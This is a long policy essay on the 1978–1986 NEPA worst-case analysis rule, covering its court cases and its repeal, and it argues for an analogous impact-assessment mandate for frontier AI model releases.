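# Worst-case impact analysis and frontier AI: the US rule of 1978 to 1986 and the case for a NEPA-style mandate

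## What an environmental impact statement is, and what an AI version would assess

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a United States law in force since 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Its main instrument is the environmental impact statement (EIS), a detailed public document on a proposed action's environmental effects and the alternatives to it. No earlier federal statute had used an impact statement, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a reference entry by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). NEPA is a procedural law. An agency must study the effects and publish its findings, but it may then go ahead with a harmful project, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 in Robertson v. Methow Valley.

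From 1978 to 1986, the regulations under NEPA also required an agency to publish a worst-case analysis if it could not find out how harmful a project might be. Whether a similar duty would suit the developers of frontier AI models (those at or near the highest level of general capability) depends on two questions. The first is what the law should require when nobody knows what an action will do. The second is whether a duty to assess and disclose changes decisions on its own.

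### From proposal to decision

The process begins when an agency proposes a "major federal action", which can include projects the government does not build itself. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) gives permits and infrastructure funding as common examples. The term excludes private projects with little or no federal money and projects whose outcome the agency does not sufficiently control. A company's project therefore comes under NEPA only if a federal agency licenses it, leases land to it or helps to pay for it.

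Most reviews end with a categorical exclusion, which is an agency's standing determination that actions of a certain type normally have no significant effect. If no exclusion applies, the agency writes a short environmental assessment when it expects no significant effect or does not know how significant the effects are. The assessment ends in either a "finding of no significant impact", which closes the review, or a decision to prepare a full EIS.

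The Environmental Protection Agency's guide *National Environmental Policy Act Review Process*, as it stood in January 2021, describes the steps for an EIS. The agency preparing the statement publishes a notice of intent, then works out with the public which issues and alternatives the study will cover. It publishes a draft, and anyone may comment on it for at least 45 days. The final statement responds to the substantive comments. At least 30 days later, the agency issues a record of decision, which explains its choice, describes the alternatives it considered and sets out any plans for reducing or monitoring the harm. If the project changes substantially or significant new information appears, the agency must supplement the statement.

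Opponents can then sue, usually arguing that the agency chose the wrong level of review or neglected some effect. The court considers whether officials took a "hard look" at the consequences and generally leaves the substance of the decision alone. But as ACUS notes, agencies frequently lost such suits even after 45 years of practice, and the courts then halted the action until the agency had complied with the procedure.

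Section 102(2)(C) of the act fixes what an EIS must contain. Under the original wording, which appears in the U.S. Code (2017), the responsible official had to cover five items:

1. the environmental impact of the proposed action;
2. the adverse effects that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead;
3. alternatives to the action;
4. the relationship between short-term local uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
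5. any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources.

Congress narrowed the list in 2023. U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), the current text, limits it to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and to feasible alternatives that meet the purpose of the proposal. The official must also analyse the harm that would follow from taking no action. The same amendments set a two-year deadline for an EIS and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for an action of extraordinary complexity.

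Congress added the impact statement to the bill out of concern that a declaration of policy alone would change nothing. At a Senate hearing in April 1969, witnesses, chiefly the political scientist Lynton Caldwell, urged Congress to add an "action-forcing" mechanism. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* describes the two aims that the courts later settled on for the statement. The agency must consider the environmental impacts of what it proposes, and it must inform the public that it has done so. Either aim can be met without the other. A statement that officials commission after making up their minds may teach the public a great deal without changing the decision, while a frank internal memorandum may change the decision without informing the public.

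NEPA also created the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body that advises the President and, for most of the law's history, told agencies how to comply. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) gives the history of that role. President Nixon directed CEQ to write guidelines in 1970, and in 1977 President Carter directed it to write binding regulations, which it issued in 1978. In 1986 CEQ amended one provision, on worst-case analysis. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025. CEQ concluded that without the order it might have no authority to bind other agencies, and it withdrew all its NEPA regulations, making the withdrawal final in January 2026. The statute remains, and agencies now apply it through their own procedures. The 45-day and 30-day periods came from the withdrawn regulations.

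### A reactor programme with unknown effects

NEPA is harder to apply to a technology that nobody has yet used at scale than to a new road, where forecasting traffic is routine. The federal appeals court in Washington considered such a technology in 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission was developing the liquid metal fast breeder reactor, which uses sodium as a coolant and turns a common form of uranium into plutonium fuel. After about ten years, a typical plant would have bred enough plutonium to refuel itself and one more reactor of similar size. The Commission accepted that it owed an impact statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant, but resisted one for the programme as a whole. It argued that the effects were remote and speculative, and that describing them would mean looking into a crystal ball.

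Wright (1973), the court's opinion in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, rejected that argument and stated what lawyers call the rule of reason. An agency does not have to foresee the unforeseeable, but it may not refuse to write a statement merely because the task involves some forecasting, since the point of the act is to predict effects before they happen. Judge Wright wrote that NEPA "requires predictions, but not prophecy". He also wrote that one function of a statement is "to indicate the extent to which environmental effects are essentially unknown", which matters more for AI. On this view, an agency has to report what it does not know as one of its findings.

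The remaining question was when to write the statement. Early in research, there is too little information for a useful one. Once the technology has proved itself, a statement can be thorough and accurate, but the money has already been spent, which adds pressure to use the technology. Wright gave agencies four things to weigh: how likely the technology is to become commercially feasible, and how soon; how much meaningful information exists about its effects and the alternatives; how far the programme is committing resources and closing off options; and how severe the effects would be.

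All four pointed the same way. Congress had put $130 million into the programme in fiscal 1972, the Commission expected to spend more than $2 billion, and President Nixon had promised a working demonstration plant by 1980. The Commission admitted that this spending had slowed the development of rival technologies. It also expected some 600,000 cubic feet of high-level radioactive waste by the year 2000, which would remain hazardous for hundreds of years. The Commission could calculate this total because it already had estimates of the waste from one plant and of the number of plants to come. It had also produced a cost-benefit analysis that ran past 2000 and used it to win funding from Congress. Wright saw no reason why forecasts the Commission had relied on for its budget should be too speculative to use in assessing environmental effects.

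The court required only a statement, which the Commission could amend as it learned more, and expressly declined to judge whether the programme was wise. The plaintiffs had not asked for the programme to be halted. Even so, *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973), a comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, called the decision a landmark because it extended NEPA from individual projects to the earliest stages of policy.

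### The same steps for a frontier model

In an AI version, the proposed action would be the release of a model, and the counterpart of the EIS would be a release assessment, in which the developer evaluates the risks in writing before releasing the model or using it internally. Wright's reasoning on timing suggests that release is late for this assessment, because by then the developer has paid for training and has a strong reason to want a return. Before training, though, there is no model to test. As in the reactor case, the developer could write one statement for the whole programme early and update it as results come in.

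Developers do make decisions before pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed this stage by at least six weeks from November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He did not attribute the delay to any particular incident. A rule that applied only at release would not cover such a decision.

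The analogy is weakest on who must do the assessment, because NEPA binds federal agencies and an AI mandate would bind companies. A developer that releases a model with its own money and without federal control over the outcome is not carrying out a major federal action, so Congress or a state would have to create a new duty. The idea has support within the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI has asked for compulsory testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment.

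Agencies, like companies, can have an interest in the projects they assess, so a company's assessment would not necessarily be less honest than an agency's. In the reactor case, the Atomic Energy Commission was promoting the technology it had to assess, and Wright quoted a commentator's complaint that experts with a vested interest were deciding which risks the public should bear. NEPA also allows a project's sponsor to draft the EIS under an agency's supervision, provided that the agency evaluates the draft independently and takes responsibility for its contents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something close to this for AI. Companies would share their own safety tests, independent bodies such as government AI safety institutes would later run tests too, and regulators might in time decide whether to authorise deployment. That last power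 would go beyond anything in NEPA, since it would limit the decision itself.

A release assessment would have to compare alternatives, including at least delay, restricted access and no release. Anthropic's postponement shows that delay is a real option. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as ready to wait longer if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. The old NEPA timetable would have taken longer than six weeks, since its two minimum waiting periods add up to 75 days, not counting the study itself.

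Restricted access ranges from use by a few vetted people to a public service that the developer can monitor and switch off. The least restrictive option is to publish the weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that open weights allow deeper inspection, including for safety research, but may be easier for malicious actors to misuse. Publishing the weights is also the form of release closest to the fifth item on NEPA's list, irreversible commitments of resources, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied.

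Not releasing a model is the counterpart of the no-action alternative, and some AI company staff take that option seriously. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies fear their unreleased models are too dangerous to release. The parallel with NEPA is imperfect because an unbuilt dam floods nothing, while a company can keep a model from the public and still run it on its own work, with whatever risk that carries. An assessment would therefore have to treat internal use as a separate option. It would also have to count what people lose if the model is not released, as the current statute requires for federal projects.

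Congress, the President, other agencies and the public read an EIS, and some of them can act on what they read. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that environmental assessment works as a form of accountability for this reason. The developer answers to a regulator, and the public can use the courts to hold the regulator to its job. They find that AI developers control most of the documentation of their systems and decide which consequences to record. The usual document is a model card, which briefly describes how a model performs and what it is for. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, object that a model card describes a changing system at only one moment. They contrast AI documentation with the EIS process, in which agencies had to respond to public comments; one statement from 2020 dealt with about 59,000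 of them. A public release assessment would also face a problem that few road projects have, because a precise description of how a model could help attackers would be useful to them.

Other effects are unknown. Developers disclose least about what happens after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on openness, the average for downstream impact was 15%, the lowest of any area. Developers probably don't disclose some of this information because they don't have it, and in some cases not having it benefits them. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a company can be liable for failing to act on dangers it knew of or could have foreseen, which gives it a reason not to look for them.

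The rule of reason would help with part of this. A developer that forecasts a model's capabilities and revenue for its investors could hardly dismiss a forecast of its harms as crystal-ball gazing. But the Atomic Energy Commission could have calculated its missing figure by multiplying the waste per plant by the number of plants. The harm from a frontier model depends on what its users attempt and on abilities that testers may not have found, so there is no per-unit rate to multiply. Wright's opinion would require the developer to state what it doesn't know, but leaves open whether the developer must also describe the worst harm possible given that uncertainty.

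## The 1978 rule: what agencies had to do when effects were unknown

CEQ answered that question for federal agencies in the NEPA regulations it issued in November 1978. Section 1502.22, "Incomplete or unavailable information", applied when an agency was writing an EIS and lacked information about significant harm its project might cause. Most agencies had to follow the regulations from 30 July 1979, and the rest from 30 November.

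CEQ conceded in the Federal Register (1985) that nothing in the official record explained why it had chosen a worst-case analysis. It said the purpose was apparently to make agencies finish their analysis, because they might otherwise give uncertain harms no weight when balancing a project's costs against its benefits.

### The steps

An agency reached the worst-case analysis only at the end of a sequence:

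1. It had to disclose in the EIS that relevant information was missing or that scientists were uncertain.
2. If the information was "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" and the overall cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it and include it.
3. If the information was essential but the cost was exorbitant, or if it was "important to the decision" and nobody knew how to get it, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
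4. If the agency then decided to proceed, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable or improbable the worst case was.

The agency could still go ahead after the fourth step, however bad the worst case looked. Gee (1983), in *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, recounts that CEQ added the requirement to discuss improbability as well as probability because several commenters on the draft had feared that agencies would have to dwell on remote disasters. Gee also explains that CEQ wrote "overall costs" to include costs other than money.

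Rosenbaum (1984), in *The NEPA Worst Case Analysis Regulation*, argued that an agency should look for gaps in its information as early as possible, because they would guide its research, and should weigh need against risk for every alternative before tentatively choosing one. He recommended doing the worst-case analysis after that choice but before the draft EIS, so that the public could comment on it.

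### "Essential" and "important"

Information was essential if the agency could not make a reasoned choice among the alternatives without it. Importance was a lower standard, met when the information mattered to the decision but the agency could still choose sensibly without it. The section did not define either word. Rosenbaum suggested a practical test, which he admitted was vague. Under it, an agency had to do a worst-case analysis if the information clearly could affect the decision, but not if the information could not reasonably cause the decision-maker to alter plans.

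The agency's duty depended on how much the information mattered and how hard it was to get. Since anything essential is also important, the combinations are as follows.

| Missing information | Obtainable at acceptable cost | Obtainable only at exorbitant cost | No known way to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Obtain it | Weigh need against risk; worst-case analysis if proceeding | Weigh need against risk; worst-case analysis if proceeding |
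| Important but not essential | Disclose the gap | Disclose the gap | Weigh need against risk; worst-case analysis if proceeding |

Rosenbaum noticed that, under the second row, an agency missing an important fact had to describe the worst case if the fact was impossible to obtain, but not if obtaining it was very expensive. He saw no reason why the price of the information should affect how an agency proceeded without it. In January 1984 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suggested that judges merge the two words into a single test of "significant" uncertainty. Within months, the same court advised trial judges in another decision to keep them separate. An AI rule copied from this text would let a developer avoid describing the worst case for an important risk by showing that the missing test was possible but far too expensive.

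### CEQ's example of the juvenile fish

CEQ explained the rule in guidance published in 1981. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes CEQ's example of a facility that draws in cooling water and, with it, an unknown number of young fish. CEQ said the agency must disclose and consider the possible loss of the commercial or sport fishery. It did not spell out how the loss of young fish could lead to the loss of the fishery, but the steps are easy to infer.

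Suppose the agency is choosing between an intake on an estuary and cooling towers that need much less water. It must first state in its EIS that the number of fish is unknown, because writing only that there are no known effects on fish would hide the gap. The number is essential if it could settle the choice between the intake and the towers. If it is essential and a year of netting near the site would give a usable estimate at a reasonable price, the agency must pay for the netting and include the result in the EIS. It then doesn't need a worst-case analysis for that gap.

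But the survey might cost more than the facility, or the larvae might be too small for any existing method to count. The agency must then weigh the need for the facility against the likelihood and size of the damage to the fish stock. If it still prefers the intake, it must describe the loss of the fishery in the EIS and indicate how likely that is. CEQ also wanted a spectrum of likelier but less drastic events, which here might include several years of poor catches. A reader who saw only the extreme case would have little idea what to expect in an ordinary year.

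The worst case in this example has a limit, because the intake cannot destroy more fish than the fishery contains. CEQ asked for "reasonable projections of the worst possible consequences" from available information, and an agency may know the size of a fishery without knowing how many young fish the intake will take from it. When the unknown quantity has no such limit, deciding where the analysis should stop is much harder.

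### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

*Sierra Club v. Sigler* was the first appeals court decision to interpret the rule, according to *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs* (McChesney 1983). The case concerned a proposed supertanker terminal in Galveston Bay, the largest estuary in Texas. About 98% of the state's commercial fishing industry relied on fish that spent part of their lives in the bay. Tankers already using the bay averaged 50,000 deadweight tons. In 1978, Galveston's port utility and a private company sought permits for the terminal, which could take ships of up to 320,000 tons. The Army Corps of Engineers issued the permits in July 1980.

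The Corps had modelled the first 24 hours of an average oil spill and concluded from this that any spill would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole, though a large one might be severe locally. The Sierra Club wanted an analysis of a supertanker losing its entire cargo. The trial judge agreed that the model could not support the Corps's conclusion, but he upheld the EIS because he thought a worst-case analysis would add nothing to it.

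Judge Gee, writing for the Fifth Circuit, reversed that part of the decision. Both sides agreed that nobody could model such a spill beyond the first day, and the risk of spills was central to the dispute, so the information was both unobtainable and important. Gee did not have to decide whether it was also essential. The Corps objected that the loss of a whole cargo was too remote to consider. Gee answered that remoteness was not one of the conditions in the rule. The agency had to describe the event and state its probability, and the official deciding on the permits could then discount it for being unlikely.

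The trial judge had also dismissed the analysis as guesswork, because the Sierra Club had offered no method for making it accurate. Gee thought that requiring one would nullify the rule, which applied only when no accurate method was available. A projection had to be based on some information, which the bay's known tides and currents provided. The projection itself did not have to meet the standard of evidence that applied to the rest of the EIS.

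But in a footnote to his opinion, Gee excused the Corps from considering "phantasmagoria hypothesized without a firm basis in evidence" or disasters that the project would not make significantly more likely. The Department of Justice later quoted the footnote in *Clark v. Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc* (1984). The Corps could also still issue the permits once it had written the analysis and considered it.

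### Herbicides in the Oregon forests

Everyone agreed that a large spill at Galveston would do damage, though not how much, but nobody could say whether the herbicides that federal agencies sprayed on Oregon forests would harm people at all. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) sprayed land near Medford every year to kill plants that competed with timber trees. Its 1978 EIS covered ten years of spraying with Silvex, 2,4-D and 12 other herbicides, but discussed only Silvex's effects on human health. For the others, it stated that no adverse effects were known. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then suspended Silvex, and the BLM continued to spray the other herbicides.

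Local residents sued, and one of the bureau's experts acknowledged that scientists were unsure whether 2,4-D caused cancer. The trial court banned further spraying until the bureau had written a worst-case analysis. Judge Eugene Wright (1983), in *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark*, upheld the ban for the Ninth Circuit. (He was not the Judge Wright of the reactor case.) The bureau argued that it did not have to analyse harms it considered improbable. Wright replied that the rule required an indication of "the probability or improbability" of the worst case, so an agency could not skip the analysis merely because it thought the worst case unlikely. The safe dose might be very low or might not exist, so significant harm was possible, and that possibility was enough to require the analysis.

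Wright rejected two other defences. The EPA's approval of the herbicides did not relieve the bureau of its own duty under NEPA. The bureau now described its spraying in short annual assessments, but this did not excuse it either, because the assessments supplemented the 1978 EIS. The Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, objecting that proof of exposure to a herbicide did not prove that the exposure might do harm. The Court declined to hear the case.

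The bureau had meanwhile written a worst-case analysis for its Eugene district that assumed a low enough dose was safe. In *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), the Ninth Circuit found the analysis inadequate. No study had established a safe dose, so the bureau had to assume that there was none and that the herbicides could cause cancer, then estimate how likely that was.

Rosenbaum explains why the court did not defer to the bureau's scientists. In an ordinary health study, an agency may choose between competing expert opinions if it gives reasons. In a worst-case analysis, it had to adopt the worst reasonable assumption. He considered the evidence on the herbicides so conflicting that an agency could reasonably have assumed that no dose was safe, so the bureau had to assume this. The bureau maintained that no credible data pointed to cancer at any dose. CEQ later cited the ruling as a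 reason for abandoning the rule.

The court decided a second case in the same opinion, on spraying by the Forest Service. Soon after the spraying began in 1979, people in Oregon's Five Rivers Valley reported miscarriages, birth defects in humans and animals, and other illnesses. The Forest Service refused county officials' request for a delay. It did no research of its own on the reports and concluded in 1981 that continued spraying would have no significant impact. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), the judges ordered the Forest Service to do original research on the health effects, because the safety data behind the EPA's approval came from a different kind of inquiry. They also extended the existing bans, which had covered only small areas, to all spraying under both programmes until the agencies complied.

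An AI developer that relied on safety tests by a supplier or a government institute would be in much the same position as the Forest Service. Under this reading of the rule, someone else's finding that a product was acceptable for general use did not establish what effects it might have where the agency meant to use it.

### When the duty did not arise

The rule covered significant effects, so an agency that could show there were none did not have to write a worst-case analysis. In *Friends of Endangered Species v. Jantzen*, the Fish and Wildlife Service had issued a permit for building on San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco. The permit allowed developers to kill or disturb some Mission Blue butterflies, an endangered species, if they carried out an agreed conservation plan. The Service made a finding of no significant impact and so, the court's opinion notes, did not need an EIS. The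 Ninth Circuit upheld the permit in May 1985, holding that the Service had complied with both NEPA and the Endangered Species Act (Environmental Law Reporter, *Friends of Endangered Species v. Jantzen*, 1985).

A possible catastrophe did not trigger the duty either, if the agency understood it well enough. Wright gave the example of a proposed dam that might collapse. The agency had enough data on a collapse to decide sensibly whether to build, so the rule would not have required a worst-case analysis. But the duty could apply to ordinary work. In 1984 a trial court ordered the Forest Service to analyse the worst case for logging in one Oregon district, because the agency had assumed it could prevent landslides onto fish spawning grounds even though its past attempts had failed.

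Some agencies could postpone the analysis. The Environmental Law Reporter's *False Pass, Village of v. Clark* (1984) summarises a case about offshore oil leases. The Ninth Circuit required no worst-case analysis of oil spills before the lease sale, because a lease gave the buyer no right to drill. Rosenbaum took this to mean that an agency could wait until the last decision that could still avert the worst case. One judge dissented, arguing that the government would not be entirely free to refuse drilling once it had sold the leases. His objection resembles the worry in the reactor case that money already spent adds pressure to continue.

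### What changed after the rulings

The rule gave agencies a reason to do research, because obtaining the missing information at a tolerable cost would spare them from publishing an alarming account of what might happen. It also stopped them from assuming that an unmeasured harm did not exist. The best evidence that the rule had either effect on actual projects comes from the herbicide programmes.

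In March and April 1984 the Forest Service suspended herbicide use on the national forests of its Region 5, which covers California and parts of Oregon and Nevada. Levi (1992), in *Salmon River Concerned Citizens v. Robertson*, attributes the suspension to the court decisions requiring worst-case analyses. Two years later the agency published a supplement to its draft EIS, in which it calculated the risks from spray drift, contaminated food and water, contact with treated plants, and smoke from burning sprayed firewood, each for a realistic, a conservative and a worst case. For example, it assumed that spray drift would reach a member of the public three times in a 70-year life in the realistic case and nine times in the worst case. The government lifted the suspension in January 1991 and let local forest managers use herbicides where essential.

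Much of this new analysis filled gaps with pessimistic assumptions rather than new measurements. The Forest Service still lacked some studies of animal cancer and human exposure. When opponents complained that it had not studied the so-called inert ingredients in the herbicides, it replied that it had overstated the risk of the active ingredients by enough to cover them. Levi accepted this. Worst-case analysis could therefore weaken the incentive to do research, because an agency willing to publish a pessimistic figure had less need to find the true one.

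District Judge James Burns of Oregon recalled that on 1 March 1984 he banned all herbicide spraying in the Forest Service's Pacific Northwest region and in BLM's Oregon districts until the agencies completed a worst-case analysis. BLM wrote and later supplemented a new EIS for its weed-control programme, and the trial court partly lifted the ban. The Ninth Circuit found the new worst-case analysis sufficient in April 1988, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Lyng* (1988).

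Forestry spraying took longer to return. The Bureau of Land Management's *Western Oregon Program-Management of Competing Vegetation* (1992) reports that the bureau treated 18,481 acres in western Oregon with herbicides in fiscal 1983 and none in fiscal 1990 and 1991. The area its workers cleared by hand rose from 24,461 acres in 1983 to 59,586 in 1990. In its 1992 decision, the bureau allowed herbicides again on up to 8,800 acres a year, but it preferred other methods and dropped several chemicals from the programme.

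The worst-case figures influenced some of the details. The bureau said it took special precautions, including a quarter-mile buffer between aerial spraying and homes, because atrazine might, on those figures, affect reproduction in members of the public. But the analysis did not by itself produce the cap on acreage. The preferred option in the bureau's 1989 EIS, which contained the new risk assessment, would have allowed spraying on up to 42,339 acres a year, more than twice the 1983 figure. The bureau reduced this to 8,800 only after publishing a draft decision for comment, reviewing newer toxicology and studying a mediated agreement the Forest Service had reached over its own spraying.

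## Why the worst-case rule was repealed in 1986, and what replaced it

CEQ first tried to narrow the rule without rewriting it. In August 1983 it published draft guidance that would have required a worst-case analysis only for effects that crossed "an initial threshold of probability". Masterman, a lawyer who supported the later repeal, attributes the attempt's failure to how the guidance read CEQ's existing regulations, which limited an EIS to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. The guidance treated extremely unlikely effects as unforeseeable. But people can foresee an event they think unlikely, and courts had held that agencies must consider unlikely effects if they would be severe. The guidance also reinterpreted a definition that governed the whole EIS, so an agency could have used it to leave improbable effects out of any statement, even when no information was missing.

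Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the 1978 regulations as CEQ's general counsel, wanted to keep the rule unchanged. Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, argued that a probability threshold would defeat the purpose of a rule written for improbable catastrophes. Governments keep nuclear plants out of city centres, he wrote, "not because of what will happen but because of what could happen". If a plant had a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, he argued, nobody would build it, and officials would need no special analysis to reach that decision. They needed one when the chance was low enough that they might go ahead.

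Yost also distinguished two meanings of "remote". Noise on an uninhabited island is remote because it bothers nobody, and an agency can reasonably ignore it. The loss of a supertanker's whole cargo in Galveston Bay was remote only because it was unlikely. He thought the guidance would have let the Army Corps of Engineers avoid the analysis that the Fifth Circuit had just ordered. He pointed out that nuclear regulators had long dismissed the most severe class of reactor accident as too improbable to consider, and had changed their policy after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

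His last argument was political. Business and environmental groups had both supported the 1978 regulations because each got provisions it valued and the other could accept. Worst-case analysis was among the provisions that mattered most to environmental groups.

CEQ withdrew the guidance in February 1984. That month, four members of the Senate's environment committee wrote to CEQ's chairman, objecting that a change would weaken NEPA's protection, according to Fogleman's *Worst Case Analyses*, a critical 1987 study of the repeal.

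### From the 1984 notice to the final rule

Pressure for a formal amendment came from agencies that had lost in court and from outside the government. In July 1984 the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative public-interest law firm, petitioned CEQ to amend the rule. On 5 December, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the Oregon herbicide case, the Department of Justice sent CEQ its own draft amendment. Fogleman concludes that the agencies, having failed in court, were trying to get the same result from CEQ.

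On 31 December 1984 CEQ published an advance notice, the step before a formal proposal, with five questions. CEQ asked how far agencies must speculate when information is missing, how they could make such an analysis useful, and whether the existing rule went beyond the rule of reason. It also asked whether there should be a threshold of severity, probability or scientific credibility, and whether "worst case" was the right term. CEQ received 161 responses, including 68 from business and industry, 33 from public interest groups and 23 from federal agencies. Most respondents saw problems with worst-case analysis but accepted that agencies had to consider possible harms even when information was missing. A minority wanted to keep the rule.

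CEQ voted to amend the worst-case rule soon after a public meeting in March 1985. By that spring, according to its general counsel, the new text had been through 28 drafts. The proposal of 9 August 1985 drew 184 comments, including 81 from business and industry, 39 from private citizens, 30 from public interest groups and 15 from federal agencies. Most commenters again favoured a change, but this is weak evidence of its merits, since business alone supplied 44% of the comments. CEQ published the final rule in the Federal Register (1986) on 25 April. It applied to any EIS begun on or after 27 May, and agencies with a statement already in progress could follow either the old rule or the new one.

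CEQ explained its reasons most fully in the Federal Register notice of August 1985. It objected that worst-case analysis had no limit, that risk experts had no method for it, that it consumed resources, and that it made agencies discuss harms for which there was no credible evidence.

### Can a worst case always get worse?

Many respondents had told CEQ that an analyst can always make a worst case worse by adding another variable. A Forest Service speaker likewise said at a symposium on the rule that whatever effect the agency described, "you could think of one that was worse still". Rosenbaum (1985) quotes and disputes this remark in *Amending CEQ's Worst Case Analysis Rule*.

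Some invented numbers show when the objection holds. Suppose an accident has a probability of 0.1 and would cause a loss of 100. An analyst makes the scenario worse by adding complications, such as a storm during an oil spill and then the failure of the clean-up equipment. Each complication cuts the probability to a tenth of its previous value and multiplies the loss by 5 in one version and by 20 in the other. The weighted loss is the loss times its probability.

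| Added variables | Probability | Loss, if each multiplies it by 5 | Weighted loss | Loss, if each multiplies it by 20 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 40,000 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 12,500 | 1.25 | 800,000 | 80 |

In both versions, an analyst who looks only for the greatest severity never finishes, so the objection is sound against an instruction to find the single worst outcome. Weighting each loss by its probability gives a different answer for each version. The weighted loss grows from one scenario to the next whenever the loss multiplier times the probability multiplier is more than 1. When the loss multiplier is 5, the product is 0.5, and the analyst can stop after a few steps because all the further scenarios together, however many there are, would add only 1.25. When the loss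 multiplier is 20, the product is 2, so each scenario matters more than the one before, and stopping early leaves out most of the risk.

A probability threshold excludes the most extreme and least likely outcomes. Suppose an agency ignores any scenario with a probability below 0.005. If the scenarios are separate outcomes, with a multiplier of 5 the agency counts 15 of a possible 20 in probability-weighted loss. With a multiplier of 20 it counts 30, but the next scenario alone would have added 40. The threshold excludes the same scenarios in both versions because their probabilities are the same, which is the arithmetic behind Yost's complaint about the 1983 guidance.

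Some cut-off may still be necessary. Masterman quotes a 1970s appeals court ruling that an event can be so improbable as to be almost totally unworthy of consideration. *Policy Issues Related to Worst Case Risk Analyses* (Spangler, 1987) discusses where to set the cut-off. One possible guide is the risk of a fatal accident that people routinely accept in their own activities. Another is to compare the costs of different safety measures and how fairly they spread their benefits. Spangler first presented the paper in 1984 and later added a note on the Chernobyl accident, which happened the day after CEQ published its final rule.

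Real losses are also limited, for example by the size of a fishery or of a tanker's cargo. If no accident could cause a loss of more than 40,000, the last scenario in the table would add 4 instead of 80.

Courts had repeatedly asked agencies for reasonable projections, not an endless search. Rosenbaum found no decision that read the rule as requiring the single worst case. He compared this standard with the duty to consider alternatives, which had never obliged an agency to describe every alternative. Fogleman likewise found no case in which a court had rejected an analysis because its scenario was not catastrophic enough. In 1986 an Oregon trial judge rejected the argument that an analysis was inadequate for that reason.

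Agencies could also misapply the rule without a court's involvement. Fogleman describes a BLM study of one exploratory oil well in a Wyoming forest, on a five-acre site that only helicopters could reach. The bureau presented a fully developed field of 210 wells as its worst case and caused a public outcry. The rule had not required a worst-case analysis, because the bureau knew what drilling the one well would do, including the effects of a blowout.

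CEQ's objection therefore applied more to the words "worst case" than to the rule as judges enforced it. The 1978 text partly addressed the objection by requiring agencies to indicate how probable the worst case was, but this worked only if someone had a rough idea of the probability. In the table, if each complication cut the probability to 0.04 of its previous value instead of 0.1, the weighted loss would shrink even with a multiplier of 20. For a new hazard, there may be nobody who knows which figure is closer.

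### Slovic's objection and the cost of compliance

In February 1985 Paul Slovic, a psychologist known for his research on risk perception, wrote to CEQ that the rule had no discernible link to the disciplines that study uncertainty. He therefore found it unsurprising that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The rule did not say how pessimistic each assumption should be or how many unlikely events to combine, so two competent analysts could reach very different worst cases from the same data.

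Fogleman answers that the courts were filling the gap. The Fifth Circuit had required enough existing data to support an analysis that was useful to the decision-maker and not unreasonably speculative. She also thought CEQ could have settled most of the agencies' difficulties with better guidance. Rosenbaum, too, proposed guidance, under which agencies could ignore contingencies too remote or minor to affect the decision. The Forest Service's later herbicide study, which used realistic, conservative and worst cases, suggests that an agency could develop a workable procedure.

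CEQ had earlier relied on the claim that nobody could do the work, but by the time of the final rule it did "not maintain that a worst case analysis is impossible to prepare", only that the technique was flawed. CEQ did not replace the technique with a method from Slovic's field. Some commenters wanted it to require risk assessment, but it left the choice to each agency because projects varied so much and a prescribed method might soon be out of date. Masterman saw this freedom as an advantage because she expected that agencies forced to write legally defensible worst cases would have little money left for other ways of evaluating risk.

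CEQ said that litigation had made agencies spend substantial time and resources on analyses that decision-makers did not find useful. It gave no figures, but Yost had offered some in 1983. Agencies filed 1,033 environmental impact statements (EISs) in 1981, including drafts, final versions and supplements, so fewer than 500 projects a year needed an EIS. Only a small proportion of those came under the rule on missing information. Opponents brought 114 NEPA lawsuits in 1981, and in the four years since the rule took effect there had been fewer than five published decisions on worst-case analysis.

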